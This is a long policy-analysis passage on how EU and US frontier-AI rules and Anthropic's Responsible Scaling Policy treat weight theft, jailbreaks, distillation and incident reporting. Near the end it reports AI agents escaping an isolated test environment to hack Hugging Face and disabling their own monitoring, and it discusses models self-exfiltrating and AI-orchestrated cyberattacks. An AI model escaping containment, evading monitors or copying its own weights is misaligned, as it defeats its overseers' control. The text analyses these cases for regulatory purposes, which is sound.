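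Anthropic gave a different reason for leaving out insiders in the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It said the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, it reasoned, so leaving them out wouldn't change the risk much. At the threshold for automated research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

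Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is more likely than weight theft, because a jailbreak can spread in a forum post and running a stolen frontier model takes expensive hardware. But the number of employees who could steal the weights is a poor guide to the harm, since a single employee could put a copy online.

A leak would also last much longer than a jailbreak. In an invented example, a jailbreak that works for 1,000 people for ten days before the company fixes it gives them 10,000 person-days with an unguarded model. A leaked copy that only 50 people have the hardware to run gives them nearly 55,000 over three years. The jailbreak would have to be more than five times as likely as the leak to contribute as much expected access. It might be, but Anthropic's explanation compares only how likely the two events are, not how long each would last.

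It is also uncertain how many people the exception covers. Anthropic's models run partly on other companies' infrastructure. If "insider" includes those companies' staff, the exception could cover many people whom Anthropic neither hired nor supervises. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard, but the exception for people with access would presumably apply there too.

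ASL-3 would do fairly well under the one-way rule proposed in the previous section. The misusers Anthropic mainly worried about had basic technical backgrounds, and the thieves ASL-3 guarded against were much more capable than that. Its weakness is that it didn't cover insiders with access, who could steal the weights and hand them to those misusers. Anthropic could have met the rule by covering these insiders or by giving evidence that they were unlikely to share what they took.

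### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a full rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped the fixed lists of controls for future models, which the company had come to find "overly rigid". Anthropic now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about its models and which attackers the argument should address.

The new version covers the same attackers for both theft and misuse. At the lowest threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. This is close to a rule that protections against theft and misuse must address the same attackers, which the laws lack. The table lists the thresholds that involve human attackers, from version 3.4 of July 2026.

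| What the model can do | Attackers to stop, by misuse or theft | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model |
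| Automate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, and insiders with the most access | Roughly SL4, with controls that bind even the chief executive | Ambitious security research, and AI analysis of logs from all critical development work |

The important difference is between the last two columns. Anthropic recommends the third column to the whole industry but doesn't commit to following it if other developers don't. For a model that could replace rare weapons experts, it thinks developers probably need security around SL4, which is meant to stop standard operations by leading state groups. In its own plan, Anthropic commits only to protections as strong as ASL-3, which wasn't meant to stop states that target the company. It may go further, but its policy doesn't require it to.

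Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused to build better protections while its competitors carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and it would lose influence and the chance to do safety research. But it promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. It also promises to match or exceed its relevant competitors' protections if all of them can make that argument.

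GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company wouldn't follow in practice. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the change and how other companies reacted. This honesty helps regulators because it puts the gap between the two columns in writing, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

At the lowest threshold, the recommendations call only for precautions against opportunistic theft, which is weaker than the ASL-3 list of hackers, terrorists and spies. This follows from matching the attackers too literally, which overlooks a more capable thief who shares a copy with small teams. The wording allows a stricter reading, since an amateur who downloads leaked weights also benefits from "theft of model weights", but the suggested precautions don't reflect that.

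The security Anthropic recommends at its highest threshold may be too weak for the attackers it is meant to stop. Those attackers include teams backed by top-tier states. Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with SL4, but on RAND's scale, defending against a top-priority operation by such a state requires SL5. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by excusing developers from guarding against actors bound by a credible safety regime, but no such regime exists yet.

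The expectations about insiders at that threshold are very different from those under ASL-3. A developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the most access couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe, and its controls should apply to the chief executive too. So Anthropic accepts that developers should guard against such insiders, but only once models are far more capable.

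Four smaller updates followed version 3.0 by July, and none changed the attackers in the recommendations. But version 3.3, in May, redefined the middle threshold, which had referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now refers to a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes, that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. This description is more useful because a tester could assemble a similar team.

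#### The version that binds

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that it would use a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and describes how the company protects its weights.

This division matters because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. The RSP recommends that developers consider the same attackers for theft and misuse, but California can't enforce that recommendation just because Anthropic wrote it down. However, according to Zhang, the March 2026 version of the compliance framework repeated the RSP's descriptions of misusers at both weapons thresholds. A company might reasonably keep its binding document cautious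 and put its ambitions in the voluntary one, but outsiders then have to read both to learn which attackers it has promised to stop.

### How the policies score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. It is the most detailed comparison of the 12 companies' policies. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 scores.

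Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. Anthropic's score predates the version 3.0 rewrite.

The criteria fall into four groups. Risk treatment, the group closest to weight security and misuse, combines measures against theft, safeguards on deployed models, and other evidence that a model is safe.

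| Group of criteria | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The study measured written commitments, and a company may do more than it publishes, so a low score doesn't show that its weights are easy to steal. The study also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a policy could gain marks for both security and safeguards while assuming a strong attacker for one and a weak attacker for the other. The benchmark is also demanding, because airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices.

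Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, a company can't really show that leaving out a particular attacker is acceptable, because there is no threshold to compare the remaining risk against. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic's explanation for excluding insiders is open to dispute, but it at least gives critics reasoning they can respond to.

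### Describing attackers more precisely

Zhang proposes that developers assign an attacker to one of several tiers for each of the six attributes listed in the previous section. The tiers come from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The most widely used cybersecurity tools work differently. MITRE ATT&CK, for example, catalogues methods that real attackers have used. This makes it useful against theft, and Anthropic's version 2.2 recommended it for that purpose. It is much less useful for predicting who might misuse a new kind of model, because most of those people haven't acted yet. This may be one reason Anthropic could list thieves by group but described misusers only in general terms.

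Existing descriptions of attackers leave out much of what the six attributes cover. The table compares the misusers described at the two weapons thresholds of RSP 3.4 with the outside thief described in the EU Code.

| Attribute | Misuser, known weapons | Misuser, new weapons | Outside thief in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Basic | Not stated separately | Experienced in cybersecurity |
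| Knowledge of the field | For example, an undergraduate science degree | Support from people with recent doctorates | Not stated |
| Organisation | An individual or small team | A well-resourced team | About ten people |
| Infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks |
| Money | Not stated | Millions of dollars | Up to €1 million |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Several months |

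The team that wants a new weapon has more money than the thief described in the Code. If it could hire good hackers, security designed for that thief might not keep it out, as in the previous section's worked case. The table also lists no time limit for either misuser, so nobody can tell how many jailbreak attempts a test should allow.

Companies could record these details in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template discussed in the previous section, which is in the public domain for anyone to copy. A company could add the six attributes to each sample tier, once for the misuser and once for the thief, and explain any differences. This would take perhaps a page and would have shown the gap between the two budgets in the worked case.

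Companies have a fair reason to hesitate, because anyone who reads a precise list of attackers can learn where the defences stop. Anthropic took that risk in version 2.2 when it published which thieves were out of scope. A more cautious company could publish the general classes of attacker and give the exact budgets, headcounts and time limits only to a regulator. Zhang notes that DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their models' weights, have mostly not described the attackers they guard against.

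## Which routes to misuse do the rules leave uncovered?

A developer can plan for every plausible attacker and still leave some routes to misuse open, because the rules omit those routes or describe them unclearly. A sensible reading of the rules would close some of these gaps, but others probably require new laws.

### Which weights are "unreleased"?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased", and New York's text doesn't define "unreleased" either. The word could refer to weights the developer hasn't published, or to the weights of a model it hasn't yet launched.

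The difference matters most for hosted models, which a company can sell through an API without publishing the weights. If "unreleased" means unpublished, the company's framework has to cover the security of those weights for as long as they stay secret. If it means not yet launched, the framework has to cover them during training, when the model is least capable, but not if they are stolen after the finished model goes on sale.

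The text of both laws gives this narrower reading some support. Each requires a transparency report, at or before deployment, that states the model's "release date", so they seem to treat release and deployment as the same thing. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 also refers to a transparency report "for each released model".

The better reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them. In the security clause, "unreleased" describes the weights rather than the model, and opening an API doesn't release any weights. Lawmakers had defined "deploy" and could have used it here if they meant undeployed models. The exception for released weights also makes more sense on this reading, because nobody can prevent the unauthorised transfer of a file that anyone may download, while weights behind an API still need protection.

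The EU Code supports the same reading, because the European Commission's text protects "unreleased model parameters" until the developer publishes or deletes them. American courts don't have to follow the Code. But companies that signed it already have to protect the weights of their hosted models, so this reading would add little to their obligations.

New York could settle the meaning of "unreleased" more easily than California, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services could define the word in one sentence. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it gives the office rulemaking power, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls this power broad and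 notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade.

Curl (2025) argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the effect of California's AI laws depends on how officials define key terms. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions only of frontier models and their developers, so "unreleased" may have no settled meaning until the attorney general sues a company over it.

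### Models weaker than one already public

The Code exempts a model from all of Commitment 6, on security, if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare the two, and one model is rarely better than another at everything.

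Suppose a company trains a model mainly on biology. The model is worse than the best open-weight model at programming, mathematics and general knowledge, but better at working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Its developer doesn't need a Security Goal for it because its average benchmark score is lower, even though a bioterrorist would prefer it to the open-weight model.

Appendix 2.2 of the Code contains a better test, which defines when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. None of the model's scores, either for general capabilities or for capabilities specific to the risk, can be more than negligibly higher than the earlier model's. The biology model would fail because one of its scores for dangerous capabilities is higher.

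There are good reasons to apply this test to Commitment 6 as well. The glossary treats the two comparisons together, and signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose. Using an average score would defeat the purpose of Commitment 6. A developer could reply that the drafters wrote the stricter test into Appendix 2.2 and left it out of Commitment 6. Guidance from the AI Office would settle which test applies.

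The glossary also limits the comparison to one version of each model, without specifying which. A chat model may score badly on a biology benchmark only because it refuses to answer, while the version without refusal training scores far higher. If the developer could use the chat model's score, it could justify not protecting the weights, even though a thief can remove the refusals. The developer should therefore compare the most capable version that anyone could obtain from the weights, including by fine-tuning them.

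The exemption doesn't seem to depend on who made the stronger model public. If a thief posts a company's weights online, they are publicly available for download, and every weaker model from other developers might then qualify. That is consistent with the reason for the exemption, but one theft could lower the security of many other models.

The exemption will also cover more models as open-weight models improve. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year, so the Code could stop requiring protection for a flagship model within about a year of its launch.

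A developer that relies on Appendix 2.2 must justify doing so in its Model Report, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to justify the exemption from Commitment 6. The AI Office may have to ask for that justification. It has grounds to ask because the AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity and contains no exemption for models weaker than a public one.

### Publishing the weights

None of the three sets of rules forbids a developer from publishing its model's weights, and the duty to secure the weights ends once they are published. As with stolen weights, the only safeguards left are those built into the model, and fine-tuning can remove its refusals. Zhang notes that people can also add new harmful capabilities. The developer can't take back the copies people already have.

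Suppose a developer releases a model whose refusals held up through weeks of testing, and six months later someone finds a cheap way to remove them. If the developer hosts the model, it can restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards, as the Code requires when a risk becomes unacceptable. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own download page but can't delete other people's copies.

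The decision to publish a model's weights therefore has to account for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The Code provides a basis for this by requiring developers to use safeguards that suit the release strategy and to consider how likely those safeguards are to become less effective. A developer should assess the model as if every safeguard that fine-tuning can remove were gone, and publish only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Filtered training data could still count in the model's favour, to the extent that tests show people can't easily teach it the missing material.

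The state laws count publishing the weights as deployment, because it makes the model available for "use, modification, copying". Large developers must therefore describe how they review their mitigations before publishing the weights. A developer reviewing them honestly would apply the same test, but neither law requires it.

The state laws are stricter than the Code about risks from information that is already public. They exclude these risks only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't dismiss the danger of its own release just because a rival's open-weight model gives the same help.

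Supporters of open release have a reasonable argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, but other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Small additions like this are hard to regulate because each developer can say its model adds little risk beyond the last one published, while the total risk keeps growing.

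Open release also gives more researchers access and makes power less concentrated. Some people argue that it helps defenders find security flaws, but an attacker needs only one flaw, and early expert polling cited by Zhang suggests that attackers may gain more in the short term. British and American government bodies have recognised restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but according to Zhang, there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

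### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a new model on an older one's answers, doesn't require the older model's weights. The state laws' security clause covers only the "modification or transfer" of weights, and most of the Code's specific controls also protect the weights. A company could implement all of these controls and still have much of its model's ability copied through distillation.

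The companies affected say distillation attacks are already happening on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign that it linked to Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) put it at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that Anthropic was able to attribute the accounts to a single operation because they shared a fixed prompt designed to extract the model's reasoning.

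A limit on each account isn't enough. A strict daily limit might have caught the Alibaba campaign at its peak, when it used roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. But the earlier campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total, which could easily look like ordinary use.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The companies reportedly spread their requests across cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is, and switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that some foreign buyers purchase logs of conversations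 from legitimate accounts, which checks on new accounts can't stop.

The accusations come from the companies whose models were allegedly copied and from their own government, and China rejects them. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 only came out in August 2025. The skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied include legal work, software engineering and mathematics, but the advisory doesn't mention weapons. The cases are good evidence of large-scale copying, but not of anyone copying dangerous knowledge of biology.

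A copy could enable misuse because it may have the original model's abilities without its safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so copied abilities could end up in a model that anyone can download.

The Code can cover distillation if the AI Office reads it broadly. Commitment 6 deals with risks from "unauthorised access" as well as theft, and using an account opened under a false identity is arguably unauthorised access. Commitment 5 suggests monitoring requests and limiting access to vetted users. A signatory should therefore write a risk scenario in which a rival copies a dangerous capability and publishes the result, then test whether its monitoring would detect the copying in time.

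The state laws are harder to interpret as covering distilled copies. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the incident involves a *frontier* model. Distillation saves so much computing that the copy might fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and neither law clearly counts the computing spent on the original. Lawmakers could close the gap by extending the definition of a frontier model to include models trained substantially on a frontier model's answers.

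Developers can act without waiting for that. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, sharing information with other developers and cloud platforms, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The last measure could harm honest customers, because anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Hosts, contractors and evaluators

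Developers also give other companies their weights or close access to them. A cloud company may run the model in its data centres, contractors may maintain the systems, and outside evaluators may test the model. The Code binds only its signatories and the state laws bind only frontier developers, so a host or evaluator that doesn't develop frontier models has no direct duty under these rules to protect the weights it holds.

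Suppose a developer stores a copy of its weights with a cloud company, and a technician there copies them to a personal drive. The developer didn't authorise the technician's copying, so under the state laws it is an "unauthorized" transfer by an external party, and the framework ought to cover it. But the developer only has to describe its own practices, and it could write that it relies on the host's security.

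The Code goes further, since its registry covers copies held elsewhere and its background checks cover contractors. It isn't clear whether a cloud company's technicians count as the developer's contractors, and the developer may be unable to vet them itself. On the most protective reading, the developer remains responsible for every copy and must secure equivalent controls by contract. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", and the case for using it is strongest when another company owns the hardware.

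Evaluators present a harder problem because good tests need close access. Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's text, they may need the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with activations (the intermediate values the model computes), gradients (how changing each weight would change the result) and logits (the raw scores for each possible next token). This internal data helps evaluators find hidden abilities, but it can also reveal more about the weights than ordinary answers do.

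The Code requires developers to take this risk into account and to choose evaluators with appropriate information security, but it doesn't specify which attackers an evaluator must be able to stop. A small research group could therefore hold an unguarded copy of a model that the developer protects against ten professional hackers.

The sensible solution is to apply the developer's Security Goal to every copy, whoever holds it. An evaluator that can't meet the goal could work on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies. The Code allows both for evaluators who test a model after launch. Working on the developer's machines could make the evaluator less independent. The Code partly addresses this by forbidding the developer to store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

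Third parties can also weaken misuse safeguards even if the weights stay secure. If a reseller hides its customers' identities, as the US agencies describe, the developer can't tell whether a hundred suspicious requests came from one person or many. A developer that relies on monitoring to justify a release should make sure its contracts with hosts and resellers give it the information it needs.

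### Cyberattacks that people direct

The state laws cover expert-level assistance with weapons, but they cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital network and write the code to exploit it. A gang member approves each step, the network fails, and 60 patients die. A person oversaw the model, and it didn't evade its user's control, so the incident seems to fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore leave such attacks out of its capability assessments, its mitigations, and its analysis of what a thief might do with stolen weights.

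Making a model ask for a person's approval is normally a safety measure, but the person who approves might be the attacker, and under the exclusion that approval could put the attack outside the law's scope.

Attacks in which people and AI models share the work are already common. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, detected in September 2025, that used Anthropic's model against roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a shift from using AI to assist such operations to using it to orchestrate them. The Straits Times reported that people often oversaw the operations rather than carrying them out themselves. One group, whose methods resembled those of the Russia-linked hackers Midnight Blizzard,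 used AI at nearly every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. It also built a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it.

These were espionage campaigns, not mass-casualty attacks, but they show how much the law's coverage depends on the interpretation of "meaningful". A hacker who chooses a target and then watches a model break in arguably provides no meaningful supervision. A regulator could also examine each part of an operation separately. If the model found the flaw, exploited it and copied the data without anyone reviewing those steps, that conduct could qualify even though a person started the campaign. On this reading, the law would cover many of the attacks in which the model carries out most of the steps, but not those in which a gang approves each one.

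SB 53's history weakens the case for reading it more broadly. Lawmakers removed help with cyberattacks from the July 2025 version, so a court could conclude that they meant to exclude human-directed attacks. The mention of AI-enabled hacking in California's findings gives a broader reading some support, but only in that state.

The EU Code doesn't have this gap, because its list of specified risks covers *enabling* large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, whoever directs them. A company that has signed the Code must assess that risk and could include the same assessment in its state frameworks, which it would have to follow once published. Companies could still leave it out of those frameworks unless lawmakers restored assistance with cyberattacks to the definition.

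## How would a regulator learn that a protection had failed, and what could it do?

A regulator will usually learn that a protection has failed only if the developer reports it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and people outside the company can't read its security logs. Jailbreaks are easier to notice because people often share them online, but only the developer can tell from its records who used one and for what. All three sets of rules therefore require developers to report certain incidents, but they differ on which failures they cover.

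### What developers must report, and how fast

The EU Code calls a reportable event a serious incident, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act call it a critical safety incident. The table compares the duties in the European Commission's text of the Code, AGORA's copy of SB 53, and S8828, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
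| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Theft of weights | Five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, but only if it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Other events | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; ten for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days for harm from a catastrophic risk, for loss of control that causes death or injury, or for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 72 hours for the same events |
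| When the clock starts | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same |
| Contents of the first report | Seven items, including the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and any link to internal use | Same |
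| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Optional | Optional |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to delay. If police told a developer on 1 March that an arrested poisoner had been using a stolen copy of its model, and the developer confirmed this on 22 March, New York's 72 hours would probably run from 1 March, because the company already had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March and so had until 6 April. SB 53 doesn't define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to settle on their own definition.

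The Code's final report is also much more useful to a regulator than anything the states require. It must include a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed or were circumvented, whereas a developer in California or New York can meet its reporting duty with a few sentences.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

The biggest difference is that both states count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt as a result. Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights to a drive and sells them to a criminal gang, and the company finds out the next day. Under the Code, the company has five days to tell the AI Office. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the state authorities may hear nothing while they have the best chance of recovering the drive or preparing for an attack.

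The duty to report would arise later if the gang used the weights to hurt someone. But the stolen copy would run on the gang's own computers and send no logs to the developer, so the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

There is a reasonable case for some condition on reporting, because the states' definition covers any "unauthorized access" to weights. Without a condition, a company might have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder. But lawmakers could have excluded trivial cases by requiring a report only when a copy had left the company's control. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to report any theft, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

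SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both stricter about reporting when a model copies its own weights than when a person steals them. If a model deceived its developer's monitoring and copied its weights to an outside server, the developer might have to report it even if no one was injured, as long as the model's behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a spy copied the same weights to the same server and no one was injured, the developer wouldn't have to report it.

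A developer could close this gap for itself by promising in its framework to report every theft, which it would then have to do. New York could close it for all developers, because S8828 lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

Employees may also report what their employer doesn't. SB 53's whistleblower section has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft that causes only damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the section protects, but it doesn't widen what the company must report. The section protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, which probably includes a security engineer who guards the weights.

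An employee could go to the attorney general or a federal authority if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated SB 53 or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An unreported theft isn't itself a violation, but it could reveal one, for example if the thief took the weights from a laptop and the company had stated in its framework that it never stored them there. S8828 has no whistleblower section. The Code mentions not retaliating against employees only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Its chairs recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

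The Code's five-day rule applies if the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover a stolen model, which was the target of the breach and not a cause. The glossary's definition of exfiltration mostly resolves this, because it includes access to or transfer of weights by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor", which clearly covers human thieves.

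A developer's stronger objection would be that copying a file had caused none of the results by which the AI Act defines a serious incident, such as death, serious harm to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. But the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately from harm to property, which would be pointless if a breach counted only when it caused such harm. A signatory that relied on the objection would also be ignoring a deadline it had agreed to.

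### When the safeguards fail instead

The reporting duties are just as uneven for misuse. The table applies them to five invented cases.

| What happens | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights, and nobody has been hurt yet | Report within five days | No report |
| Someone uses stolen weights to kill three people | Report within five days for the breach and ten for the deaths | Report, if the developer learns of the link |
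| Someone jailbreaks the hosted model and uses it to kill three people | Report within ten days | Probably no report, because the harm is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk |
| Researchers find a universal jailbreak, and nobody has been hurt | No incident report, but the developer may have to redo its risk justification | No report |
| A gang directs a model step by step in an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die | Report within two days if the disruption is serious and irreversible, otherwise within five | Probably no report, because people directed the attack |

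Under the California and New York laws, a theft of model weights is reportable if it leads to even one injury, but misuse of a hosted model is generally reportable only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This is a poor arrangement for a regulator that wants information, because the lower threshold applies to misuse that developers can't observe. A developer must report a murder committed with a stolen copy of its model, but not one committed with the model it hosts, even though its logs contain the murderer's account and messages.

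The higher threshold for misuse keeps the state from being overwhelmed with reports, since a popular model may play a small part in many ordinary crimes. But it also excludes a jailbreak that helped kill three people with a chemical weapon, which would be a useful warning of a much larger attack.

### When a theft reopens the risk decision

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The European Commission's examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one.

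Theft of the weights undermines a developer's case for release if that case depends on filters at the API. The developer must then repeat the full risk assessment and add protections if the risks are no longer acceptable.

A theft wouldn't always require this. If the developer had shown that the model couldn't give dangerous help even without safeguards, its case didn't depend on keeping the weights secret and would probably still hold.

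Repeating the assessment after a theft mainly benefits later models, because the developer has to consider whether the same thief could return for the next set of weights. It can't undo the theft, and withdrawing the hosted version doesn't affect the thief's copy. The AI Office could also act sooner, since the initial incident report must include any recommendations for what the authorities should do.

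The Code sets no fixed deadline for finishing the update. The developer should do so "within a reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days after its managers approve the update to give it to the AI Office. The six-monthly update for a developer's most capable models may not prevent a long delay, because the Code waives it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, and theft changes none of these.

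Measure 7.6 is usefully broader than the incident duties because it covers near misses and similar models. A failed attempt to steal the weights could require an update if it revealed a serious weakness, and a theft from one company might oblige its competitors to reconsider their own security. The state laws contain nothing comparable, so a developer in California or New York whose weights were stolen wouldn't have to reassess the model unless its framework said so.

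### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these duties work in practice. OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. AI agents running on the models escaped, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California later alleged in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

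OpenAI's controls on its own models failed, and another company suffered a cyberattack as a result. None of these accounts involves theft of OpenAI's weights or misuse of its models by an outsider.

The Code fairly clearly required OpenAI, as a signatory, to report the attack. The five-day deadline explicitly covers cyberattacks. The attack happened during testing, but the Code requires incident reporting "along the entire model lifecycle". OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and must have known of its models' involvement by then. Unless the circumstances were exceptional, its initial report to the AI Office was due no later than 26 July.

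It is much less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California, because each of the four kinds of critical safety incident has a condition that may not have been met:

- *Access to weights.* This counts only if it results in death or injury, and there were no reports of either.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is the right kind of conduct, but none of the accounts puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.
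- *Loss of control.* OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again this counts only if it causes death or injury.
- *Deceiving the developer.* This needs no injury and fits best. But the agents must have used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

On the last point, a prosecutor could argue that several hundred agents breaking out and attacking another company shows a greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that escaping through a technical flaw isn't deception. If the attack did qualify, the 15 days ended on 5 August at the latest. New York's law wasn't yet in force. It has a shorter deadline but uses the same definitions, so it wouldn't have settled whether the attack qualified.

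A later disclosure fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Because the agents were already deployed, the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether their behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and a company has an interest in deciding that it didn't.

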